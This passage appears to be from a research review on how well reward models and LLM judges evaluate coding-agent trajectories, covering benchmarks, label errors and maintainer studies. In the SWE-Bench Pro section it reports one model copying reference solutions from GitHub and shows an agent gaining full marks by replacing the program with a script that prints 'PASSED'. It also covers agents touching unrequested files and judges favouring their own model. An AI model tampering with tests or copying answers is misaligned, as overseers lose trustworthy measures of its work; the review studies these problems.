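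Scores on established benchmarks predicted plain accuracy in TRACE poorly. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of chat reward models, but its plain accuracy was mid-range on completion and edits. By position-consistent accuracy, it ranked third on completion and first on edits. The comparison covers only six models and lacks many of their benchmark scores, so it shows only that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee high plain accuracy in TRACE.

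### Larger reward models on code

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested much stronger reward models on about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. One sample in each pair is better on correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Some pairs come from programming contests and some contain inserted bugs. Others show code before and after a merged change to a single file on GitHub, which is closer to an agent's work, although the evaluator doesn't see the rest of the project.

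They then ran two harder tests on selected models. In one, each model ranked 40 solutions to a contest problem, and Hits@10 measures how well it placed correct solutions in the top ten. The other used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that researchers had altered with tricks for fooling judges. The last two columns below are for Python.

| Reward model | Training | Correctness pairs | All pairs | Hits@10 | Altered pairs |
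|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | General | 87.7% | 81.2% | 29.3% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General | 87.3% | 80.0% | 91.4% | 57.7% |
| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4% | 79.1% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Code | 73.7% | 63.0% | 22.3% | 64.8% |
| Themis-RM-8B | General, then code | 91.8% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 74.5% |

On ordinary pairs, general preference training carries over well. The Skywork model identifies the correct program as often as CodeScaler, a code reward model of the same size, and both do much better than the larger AceCodeRM-32B. Themis-RM does better still, but Paul and colleagues collected much of its training data the same way as the benchmark data, from earlier changes in other repositories. That gives it an advantage over models not trained on this kind of pair.

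The two kinds of training give different results on the altered pairs. Skywork's accuracy is close to chance, while CodeScaler's is 18 points higher. The gap is 17 points between their 4-billion-parameter versions and 12 points between the 1.7-billion ones. The ranking test is less clear, since Athene-RM, a general model, and AceCodeRM, which was trained on code, both do very badly. Athene-RM is another model that has high pairwise accuracy but selects poorly.

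Themis also provides evidence that general preferences can help. Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on code preferences, with and without first training it on about 110,000 mostly general preferences. In a version of their method without the auxiliary training losses, the earlier stage raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.2%. Some of this gain may not come from chat, because more than a third of the earlier stage's data came from a code-search collection.

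BigCodeReward is a collection of human preferences between coding responses. The evaluator sees program output and screenshots as well as the responses. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) used it to test Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general-purpose model that can read images, as an LLM judge. The model agreed with people 60.4% of the time. It could also answer that the responses were tied, so random guessing would give 33%, and the figure isn't comparable with the two-way accuracies in TRACE.

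They then used a fifth of the data to find recurring differences between the human votes and the judge's explanations, and wrote guidance about what the judge had missed. With this guidance and a procedure for comparing responses one criterion at a time, the same model reached 66.3%. This suggests that some of its errors came from applying the wrong criteria rather than from failing to understand the code. The experiment didn't include a chat reward model, so it provides little direct evidence about transfer.

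### Choosing the next tool call

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRBench, which tests evaluators on tool use. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Each of the 2,983 comparisons pairs a correct response with an incorrect response from one of seven strong models.

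They also trained ToolRM, a family of models that write a critique of two responses and choose the better one. To create training labels without human votes, they compared each response with a known correct one. A response scores zero if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats a call. Otherwise, each required call gets a match score based on the most similar call to the same function:

match = identical argument-value pairs / all distinct argument names in the two calls.

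The response's score is the average over the required calls. For example, if the correct call books a flight from Oslo to Rome on May 3 and the response has the right cities but the wrong date, its score is 2/3. The higher-scoring response in each training pair is the preferred one.

| Evaluator | Type | All comparisons | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | LLM judge | 64.2% | 41.0% |
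| Skywork Critic (70B) | Fine-tuned judge | 60.3% | 47.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | LLM judge | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| ToolRM, from the same model | Trained to critique tool use | 71.9% | 52.1% |

Two reward models trained on general preferences beat Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the frontier judges, and nearly matched ToolRM. This seems to contradict the warning about chat reward models, but one of the two, InternLM2-7B-Reward, isn't purely a chat model. It was trained on 2.4 million preference pairs covering code and mathematics as well as dialogue.

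But the scoring rule again favors reward models that output a number. A judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% for judges and 50% for these reward models. Li, Tu and colleagues note that Skywork-Reward beat Skywork Critic although both learned from similar preferences, and suggest that models with numerical scores may generalize better to tool use. The scoring rule could explain the whole gap. If Skywork Critic's choice changed with the order on 20% of the pairs, giving it half credit for those pairs would raise its accuracy to 70.3%. In TRACE, the same model failed to give a consistent choice on 17% to 43% of pairs.

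The comparison between ToolRM and its base model avoids this problem because the same rule applies to both. Training on 30,000 pairs of tool-use responses raised accuracy by 14 points overall and by 19 points on multi-turn tasks, even though the training pairs covered only single steps. None of the training data came from the leaderboard. These gains are good evidence that training on tool use helps an evaluator, but they don't show whether chat training had held it back.

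### Whole trajectories with tools

Plan-RewardBench, from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, is the closest of these benchmarks to an agent's full record. Its 1,171 pairs contain user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but the tasks are general ones rather than software projects. They fall into four families:

- Complex planning (484 pairs) requires several dependent steps, sometimes with a change of instructions partway through.
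- Error recovery (361 pairs) includes failed calls or empty results, and the better agent finds the cause instead of repeating the call.
- Irrelevant or missing tools (275 pairs) tests whether the agent answers directly or admits that it lacks a tool.
- Safety refusal (51 pairs) includes cases such as a long, harmless session about a clinic's tablets that ends with a request to bypass their badge check.

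About 70% of the trajectories come from ordinary agent runs. The researchers made others by introducing specific faults, such as an arithmetic mistake or a dropped constraint. For the near misses, they had a language model add one flaw to the agent's visible text in a high-scoring trajectory, leaving the tool calls and outputs unchanged. The bad trajectory might follow an outdated instruction or explain an error less well, but its length and style stay nearly the same, so an evaluator can't reject it just for being shorter or badly formatted.

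The judges saw each pair in both orders and their results were averaged, so chance accuracy is 50% for every evaluator. The evaluation also included generative reward models, defined as models trained to write a critique and choose a winner.

| Evaluator | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Irrelevant or missing tools | Safety refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 68.8% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
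| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 45.8% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Reward model | 66.2% | 67.1% | 62.9% | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 61.4% | 75.4% | 65.5% | 56.9% | 66.5% |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | 62.1% | 67.2% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 66.5% |

The average also includes three other groups of planning tasks. The best LLM judge leads the best reward model by less than a point, and nothing here matches the seven-point lead that InternLM2-7B-Reward had over Claude Sonnet 4 on TRBench. This suggests that TRBench's scoring rule may have lowered the judges' scores, though the tasks also differ.

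The Skywork model was right on 87.3% of correctness pairs in Themis and only 66.5% of the pairs here. The drop can't all be attributed to poor transfer, because these pairs were hard for every evaluator. The reward models are most clearly weak on safety refusal, where they all score close to chance and GPT-5 scores 84.8%. But that family has only 51 pairs and is the least relevant to fixing bugs.

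The reference labels also come from language models. A panel scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and pairs were kept only if a direct comparison gave the same winner. These labels could favor LLM judges over reward models, especially judges related to the panel's models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5 has the highest accuracy on safety refusal, and Gemini 3 Flash has the highest on irrelevant or missing tools. In an audit of 291 pairs, human annotators agreed well with one another (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 to 0.86). The published figures don't show how often the annotators agreed with the panel.

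A separate test avoids these labels. For each task on the Berkeley leaderboard, evaluators chose among four attempts by one agent, and the leaderboard's own checks determined whether the chosen attempt was correct. Random selection scored 49.3% and perfect selection 61.5%. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1%, or 48% of the possible gain, while the Skywork model reached 52.1%, or 23%. Qwen-Plus therefore gained about twice as much from selection, although the two models were only 3.5 points apart on Plan-RewardBench. The Skywork model still beat random selection despite having no special training for agents.

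### Accuracy on long trajectories

Wang, Hu and colleagues report that accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and falls sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators do worse than chance. The accuracy of LLM judges falls the most, probably because their prompt contains both trajectories. Reward models process one trajectory at a time, and their accuracy declines more gradually.

The drop above 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. The longest trajectory has 29,622 tokens, including tool descriptions, and the average length in each group of tasks is between about 1,200 and 6,600, so only pairs with the longest trajectories could exceed 32,000 tokens.

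The results differ when trajectories are grouped by number of turns instead of tokens. On trajectories with 16 to 20 turns, LLM judges averaged 71.8% and reward models 64.8%. With 31 or more turns, the judges averaged 65.8%, while the reward models fell to 52.0%, nearly chance. However, the groups contain different kinds of task. Tasks with irrelevant or missing tools average just over two turns, while hard multi-turn planning tasks average about 21, so differences between the groups aren't due to length alone.

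Coding trajectories are much longer than most in Plan-RewardBench. Even the successful SWE-Gym trajectories from 2024 were longer on average than almost all of them, and newer tasks produce far longer ones. If accuracy really falls to 52% after 31 turns, reward models would be almost useless for these tasks. But Plan-RewardBench can't establish that, because it has few long trajectories and none from a software repository.

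### Trajectories from software repositories

Studies that compare reward models on SWE-bench attempts have generally used models trained on coding trajectories. In September 2026, Yao and colleagues used two reward models as baselines, SWE-RM and the OpenHands critic, both built for coding agents. Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with two others, also built for coding agents. These studies show which coding reward model does best, but not whether a good chat reward model would have done as well.

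The closest thing to such a test is the SWE-Critix study's untrained 30-billion-parameter model, which recognized almost no failed attempts. But it was a general-purpose model answering a prompt, not a reward model that gives a numerical score. A chat reward model might give nearly every attempt a high score and still rank them well.

### Possible causes of poor transfer

If chat reward models rank coding attempts badly, the length of the trajectories could be one reason. Shum and colleagues' reward model was trained on coding trajectories, yet it lost most of its value for selection when it could read only 32,000 tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026) also attributes the errors of yes-or-no reward models for coding agents to long, noisy inputs, but as motivation for a different design, not as a finding. Length could therefore hurt any reward model, regardless of its training. But it can't explain the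 poor results in TRACE, where the two reward models scored between 46% and 55% on pairs that fit into their context.

Plan-RewardBench provides some evidence against the possibility that command output and error messages look too unlike chat for chat-trained reward models to judge. On error recovery, where trajectories contain explicit failures, the Skywork model scored 75.4%, slightly above the best LLM judge's 74.9%. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that reward models can use such signs of failure even when they judge plans poorly. Failures in coding logs may be harder to interpret, since a failed test can mean that the patch is wrong, the test was already broken, or a dependency is missing.

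Training on chat preferences could also teach a model to reward how an answer looks. The best evidence comes from the altered pairs in Themis, where general and code-trained models were equally accurate until misleading features were added. In coding, a confident closing message could mislead a model in a similar way. The R2E-Gym reward model was trained on coding trajectories, yet it accepted a failed attempt and focused on the agent's confident claims, so training on trajectories may not remove the problem.

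LLM judges have similar biases. TRACE used a language model to mark which response in each pair was better on qualities such as clarity or robustness, then used logistic regression to estimate how much weight developers and each judge gave to each quality when choosing a response. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers did to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. In one completion task about stock prices, the developer chose code that set the first value explicitly, while five of the eight judges with consistent choices preferred a more compact version. On Plan-RewardBench, evaluators often rewarded agents for making unnecessary tool calls or retrying a failed call without changing it.

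Finally, the text a reward model reads may not show whether the code is correct. A two-line patch can look right but fail because of code in another file. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models did much worse on pairs from GitHub changes than on contest programs, which usually contain everything needed to judge them. Missing context could explain this, but so could unfamiliar code. Missing context would also limit a specialized reward model that reads the same text, so it can lower the accuracy of both kinds of model without making chat-trained models less accurate than specialized ones.

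Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of one base model, one on pairs of chat answers and the other on an equal number of pairs of coding trajectories, and testing both on attempts that fit into their context. Removing the agent's closing messages would show how much each model depends on them, and removing the command output would show how well each uses it. Public collections already contain hundreds of thousands of coding trajectories with test results, so researchers wouldn't have to create the test data from scratch.

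### Why specialized judges did no better in TRACE

Chat training may not be to blame for judges' errors, because specialized training doesn't seem to help. TRACE found that its four fine-tuned judges didn't reliably beat general-purpose models, and concludes that training data and specialization can't be the only causes of the errors.

But these judges, such as Prometheus 2 and Atla Selene, were trained to evaluate responses in general, not on developers' choices or agent trajectories. Their results show that general evaluation training doesn't carry over particularly well to code preferences, which is compatible with the warning about chat reward models. The results don't show how much training on data from the target task would help, but ToolRM's 14-point gain over its own base model suggests that it can make a large difference, at least for tool calls.

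The objection is stronger against the idea that chat training does harm. Skywork Critic and Llama-3.1-70B Instruct are the same size and from the same model family, but only Skywork Critic had extra training as a judge. With half credit for inconsistent pairs, Skywork Critic scored 1 point higher on completion, 2 on edits and 3 on chat, all differences small enough to be chance. The extra training apparently had little effect either way. Together with the benefit of general preferences in Themis, this makes it more likely that chat reward models lack something they need for coding trajectories than that they have learned something that makes them worse at judging these. If so, a chat reward model could be a sensible place to start, and further training on a modest number of coding trajectories might be enough.

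## Agreement with expert reviewers, and the errors in the tests

A reward model that correctly predicted every hidden test result would still approve many patches that a project's maintainers would reject. In March 2026, METR published the most direct measurement of this gap. It recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

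The patches came from agents running five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR was lenient in some respects, removing stray debugging files before the review and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

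Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also slipped in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so that an agent whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. That is about 37% of the passing patches, or 55% after the correction. METR's estimate that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged comes from the corrected figure. The gap between the two rates is 35 percentage points before the correction and 24 after it.

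### How far the correction can be trusted

Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good agent patch by mistake as a good human one. If they recognized some of the old human patches, the 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. On the other hand, inconsistent reviewers also accept some patches they should reject, which the correction does not account for.

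The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the corrected share of passing patches that maintainers would reject ranges from about a third to a little over half. But METR got a similar result with a different criterion, which counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, and the agents' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

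The reasons maintainers reject passing patches matter for judging evaluators. If a patch doesn't fix the reported problem or breaks other code, the tests missed a bug and the "success" label is wrong. If a patch works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, the label is right about behavior and the maintainer is objecting to code quality. METR found both kinds of rejection, in proportions that varied by agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches with faults in core functionality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often, but many of its additional passing patches had poor code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on quality.

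These results also let us evaluate the tests against the maintainers' judgments. Across all 475 attempts, the test results match those judgments about 65% of the time, on the 210 failures and about 99 of the 265 passes. Rejecting every patch would match them 79% of the time. Both figures assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR made the same assumption and checked it on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues.

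METR lists several limitations. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 repositories and one scaffold. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, and the issues were old. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model dates from September 2025, and current agents may do much better or worse with reviewers.

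### Wrong patches that pass, and correct patches that fail

Maintainers' decisions reflect taste as well as correctness, while audits of the tests cover only correctness. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on both the human fix and agents' patches that had already passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

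In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both the x and y values were missing. An agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only the x value was missing. Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The benchmark's software also misread some test logs, for instance when a test's name and result were on different lines. Fixing this exposed more wrongly passed patches and brought the total to 169.

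The 15.7% applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests. If passing patches were spread evenly over all 500 tasks, the 92 wrong ones would be less than 1% of the total. The true share could be higher, because a generated test catches only the faults it triggers. METR's much larger figure includes rejections for code quality, so the two results don't conflict. The projects also differ, since 83% of the 92 wrong patches were for Django and SymPy, and METR had no maintainers from either.

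Tests can also reject correct work, as OpenAI reported in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. The problem seems worse in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 longer tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI audited that benchmark in July 2026 and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues revised the whole benchmark with the help of 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on it. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set.

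| Main defect | Tasks repaired or discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading script or environment | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Insufficient tests | 34 | Wrong patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
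| Other | 21 | Varies |

In one task from the security scanner vuls, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the human fix removed the `.app` ending, which the instructions didn't mention. The engineers added this detail to the instructions. After each such repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it using only the new text.

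The 66% is not the share of wrong labels, because many repairs only stopped a grading script from running unrelated tests, which would have changed the result on some attempts but not others. A few edits fixed no defect. Most of the defects in SWE-Bench Pro made correct patches fail, whereas Yu and colleagues looked only for errors in SWE-bench Verified that made wrong patches pass.

An agent can also be marked successful without solving the task. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Only 237 of those successes remained after the researchers blocked access to the site. They also showed that an agent could leave the source code untouched, replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED", and get full marks from the original grading software. A reward model trained on such trajectories would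 learn to give high scores to copying and tampering.

These error rates can't be averaged because they apply to different things. METR's applies to passing patches from five agents, Yu and colleagues' to passing patches on 26 weak tasks, and OpenAI's to tasks. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well tests establish correctness and declined to pool their results for the same reason. They also warn that valid patches can be rejected for differing from the human fix. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' fixes.

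### Passing attempts with a poor process

Two unrelated papers from 2026 are called *AgentLens*. The one cited in earlier sections came from the company Explyt in July. Microsoft researchers published the other in May. It looks for what they call lucky passes, in which the agent reaches a correct patch badly.

*AgentLens*, published in May, covers 1,815 OpenHands trajectories from eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Software labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or organizing. It then merges several passing attempts at a task into a map of known routes to a solution, and compares each remaining attempt with the map. An attempt scores higher, out of 100, if it follows similar steps in a sensible order, and lower if it goes backwards or blindly repeats failed actions. Passing attempts that score below 47 are classed as "lucky".

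By this definition, 122 of the 1,136 passing attempts, or 10.7%, were lucky. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky.

The cut-off is based on an automatic score rather than on anyone's opinion of the attempts. The researchers chose it because it best separated passing from failing attempts in a pilot study, then applied it to a score with a different formula. A lucky pass is therefore a passing attempt that looks somewhat like a failed one. The paper classifies 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid solutions that took an unusual route, and excluding them lowers the rate of lucky passes to 9.4%. It describes another 41 as incomplete fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests. If that is right, 3.6% of the passes are mislabeled, but software assigned this category too, using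 signals such as how little of the known solution an attempt covered.

Whether a reward model should mark down a lucky pass depends on what the score is for. A developer choosing a patch to submit needs the code to be right, regardless of the agent's detours. Someone choosing trajectories to train another agent on would not want to teach it to repeat failed commands. Test labels don't distinguish lucky passes from other passes, so a reward model that gave lucky passes low scores would appear less accurate.

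### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

A judge that is right about 90% of attempts appears only 82% accurate, as an earlier section showed, if 10% of the labels are wrong and those mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the mistakes aren't independent, the size of the distortion depends on how many they share:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − e + 2b,

where e is the share of attempts with a wrong label, and b is the share on which the label and the judge are both wrong.

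| Share of the labels' mistakes that the judge repeats | b | Measured accuracy of a judge that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
| One in ten (independent mistakes) | 1% | 82% |
| Half | 5% | 90% |
| All | 10% | 100% |

Measured accuracy is higher than true accuracy whenever the judge repeats more than half of the errors in the labels. A reward model trained on test results could easily do this, but a judge without that training might too. For example, a patch that handles only the example in the bug report can pass a narrow test and also look convincing to a reader.

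The formula also implies that the true accuracy lies within e of the measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels in the SWE-Critix study were wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 88%, given the measured accuracy of 78%. That range is wider than most of the differences between reward models in this field.

AUC behaves in a similar way. Let α be the share of labelled successes that are really failures and β the share of labelled failures that are really successes. If the mislabelling is unrelated to the scores, then

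measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The measured AUC moves toward 0.5 because some comparisons are now between two successes or two failures, and the evaluator can do no better than chance on those. With α at 15% and β at 4%, a true AUC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78.

If the tests pass some wrong patches but never fail correct ones, a perfect judge can look too strict. Suppose 100 patches pass weak tests, but 10 of them are wrong. A judge that accepts all 100 has a measured success recall of 100%, while a perfect judge rejects the 10 wrong ones and has a measured recall of 90%. The checklist judge was probably also right to give some passing patches low scores.

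Label errors also cluster by task. If a test requires a name that the instructions never mention, nearly every attempt may fail. If all of them fail, the task drops out of comparisons between attempts at the same task, but it still lowers plain accuracy. If a few attempts guess the name, the task stays in those comparisons, and the evaluator loses credit for failing to predict which attempts guessed correctly.

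### Judges compared with people who read the trajectories

Instead of using test labels, researchers can have people read the trajectories and compare their verdicts with a judge's. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a benchmark of unwanted side effects, such as an agent changing files that nobody asked it to touch. Three annotators read 200 agent runs and answered four yes-or-no questions about each. The majority answer became the reference label for three LLM judges. Agreement is reported as Cohen's kappa.

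| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it leave the environment intact? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it avoid wasting resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

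The percentages look good for three of the four questions, but most of the kappas are close to zero. Kappa, written κ, compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_e is how often the two sides would match if their answers were unrelated, calculated from how often each side gives each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

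When one answer is very common, chance agreement is high. Suppose the annotators find that an agent damaged its environment in one run out of 200, and the judge reports damage in 14 other runs. They agree on 185 runs, or 92.5%. By chance they would agree on

0.995 × 0.93 + 0.005 × 0.07 = 92.6%,

so κ is −0.01. These are the values in the table for Gemini 3 Flash on this question. In this example the judge missed the only real violation and raised 14 false alarms, while a judge that always answered "no damage" would have agreed with the annotators 99.5% of the time.

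Do and colleagues correctly point out that when violations are rare, a few disagreements are enough to reduce κ to zero despite high raw agreement. A low κ in such a sample therefore doesn't prove that the judge is guessing, but a sample with hardly any violations also can't show that the judge detects them. In the benchmark's main results, the same judge reports damage to the environment in up to 53% of runs for one combination of agent and task type, and the comparison with annotators provides little support for that figure.

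The question about instructions is the closest to what a reward model has to decide, which is whether the agent did the job. It was also the hardest question for two of the three judges. Do and colleagues think this is because a judge has to follow every action in a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the request. Gemini 3 Flash had a modest κ of 0.37, and the other two did slightly worse than chance.

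The published agreement and κ values imply that one of the two answers accounted for roughly 75% to 85% of the annotators' labels, so always giving that answer would have matched the annotators more often than any of the judges did, including Gemini at 72%. Gemini still has a positive κ because it told the two kinds of run apart to some extent, much as SWE-Critix did on the R2E-Gym tasks. The jobs were also small, such as completing one function or moving it to another file, so a judge could do worse on a full bug fix.

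### Why agreement about steps isn't agreement about quality

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports much better agreement. The judge, GPT-5.5, labeled what agents were doing at each point in a trajectory. On SWE-bench tasks, it sorted each turn into five categories: finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix, or something else. On command-line tasks, it sorted individual actions into ten types. For failed SWE-bench attempts, it also named the first stage that went wrong.

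Three people labelled 200 trajectories in the same way. They agreed with the judge on 94.2% of 15,610 labels, with a κ of about 0.93. The κ is almost as high as the raw agreement because the labels fall into many categories, so chance agreement is only about 18%. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can describe what an agent is doing.

Accuracy in labeling turns is very weak evidence that the judge can tell good work from bad. For the `kernS` bug in SymPy, an agent that fixes the function correctly and one that fixes it wrongly might both search for the code, reproduce the crash, edit a line and run the tests. Their turns would get identical labels, so a judge could label every turn correctly without being able to tell which patch works.

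The failure-stage labels come closer to a judgement of quality, but they make up only 50 of the 15,610 labels. The judge also had information that a developer with an open bug lacks, namely that the attempt had failed and which files the human fix had changed. That information makes it fairly easy to decide whether an agent ever found the right file.

Fan and colleagues also gave each person a different third of the trajectories. Agreement with the judge ranged from 88.7% to 98.4% across the three people. Each trajectory had only one human label, so we can't tell whether the people or the trajectories caused the difference, and there is no human agreement rate to compare with the judge's.

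The May *AgentLens* reports a nearly identical κ of 0.933. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 individual actions as exploring, implementing, verifying or organizing, and the software's labels matched the consensus 93.8% of the time. This supports the labels that the quality score is based on, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the score or call the 122 lucky passes poor work.

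### How reliable the human labels are

If judges and people disagree about a long trajectory, the people may be wrong. The July *AgentLens* argues that human annotation of long trajectories is unreliable. That is plausible, but the informal trials mentioned earlier are weak evidence for it, and the paper publishes no figures from them.

METR's study offers stronger evidence that experts are inconsistent, though it covers patches rather than trajectories. Maintainers in the study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. If all of these merged patches deserved acceptance, an ideal judge would agree with the maintainers on only 68% of them. Each patch apparently had a single reviewer, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between maintainers and how much from standards that changed over the years.

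More annotators per trajectory would help correct careless mistakes. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. But people tired by the same long log or convinced by the same confident closing message will tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote won't remove those. The Do study used three annotators for every run, which makes its labels better than a single reader's. But it reports only how the judges compared with the majority, not how often the annotators agreed with each other, so a judge's 72% on instruction following could be far below human performance or fairly close to it.

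### Ranking two attempts that both pass

Test results can't show which of two passing attempts is better, so how well an evaluator ranks passing attempts doesn't affect its pairwise accuracy or best-of-K result.

As agents improve, both attempts pass in more of the pairs. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro, so both attempts should pass in about 99% of the pairs it produces for the same task. Choosing between attempts by an agent that strong almost always means judging which of two passing patches is better.

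METR's results suggest that passing patches often differ in quality, since maintainers accepted some and rejected others. But it is mostly unknown whether an evaluator can detect the difference. In the checklist study, only the grading model checked the objections to passing patches, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses the agent's own model to rank passing attempts. The May *AgentLens* gives passing attempts different scores but has no human rankings to check them against. The closest human labels are developers' choices between single pieces of code, which judges predicted only moderately well.

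The July *AgentLens* has the most relevant procedure. An LLM judge reads two trajectories for the same request, along with an earlier review of each, and compares them on one quality at a time, such as the end result or the use of tools. The method doesn't require trajectories that passed, but it would work on two that did. Swapping the order of the trajectories made little difference to the average scores in the two pairs of agents tested.

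The choice of judge mattered more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 157 comparisons between an agent running GPT-5.5 and one running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They picked different winners in 23% of them. In 18%, each judge picked the agent running its own model, and in 5%, each picked the agent running the other model. How pleasant the agent was to work with, the most subjective quality judged, accounted for 11 of the 29 cases in which both judges favored their own model and none of the cases in which both favored the other. Both judges still favored the GPT-5.5 agent on average. So when two attempts are close in quality, the result can depend on which company's model is the judge, and agreement between two judges from the same company would be poor evidence that either is right.

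With small changes, METR's design could provide a better test of evaluators. Its five agents attempted the same issues, so many issues should have several passing patches, including some that maintainers accepted and some they rejected. An evaluator could rank those patches, and its pairwise accuracy against the maintainers' decisions would show how well it distinguishes between patches that all pass the tests. Two maintainers would need to review each patch independently, so that researchers could see how often experts agree on which patch is better. Without the second review, researchers couldn't tell whether an evaluator that agreed with maintainers on 65% of pairs was a poor judge of code or about as good as another maintainer.

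## Merged pull requests and surviving code as the measure of success

METR had to recruit maintainers to find out which patches they would accept. Maintainers already make that decision about every pull request, and GitHub records it, so a company with its own coding agent can collect decisions about real work without writing tests. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published reward models trained on such records from people using the OpenHands agent. They conclude that training on benchmarks alone doesn't prepare a reward model for real work.

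### Cutting conversations into segments

Unlike a benchmark task, which has one request and one result, a real conversation can contain many requests, and a later one often changes or undoes earlier work. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each conversation into segments, each of which starts with a user's message and ends when the agent calls the tool that reports it has finished. Their 38,241 conversations contain 151,837 segments, about four each.

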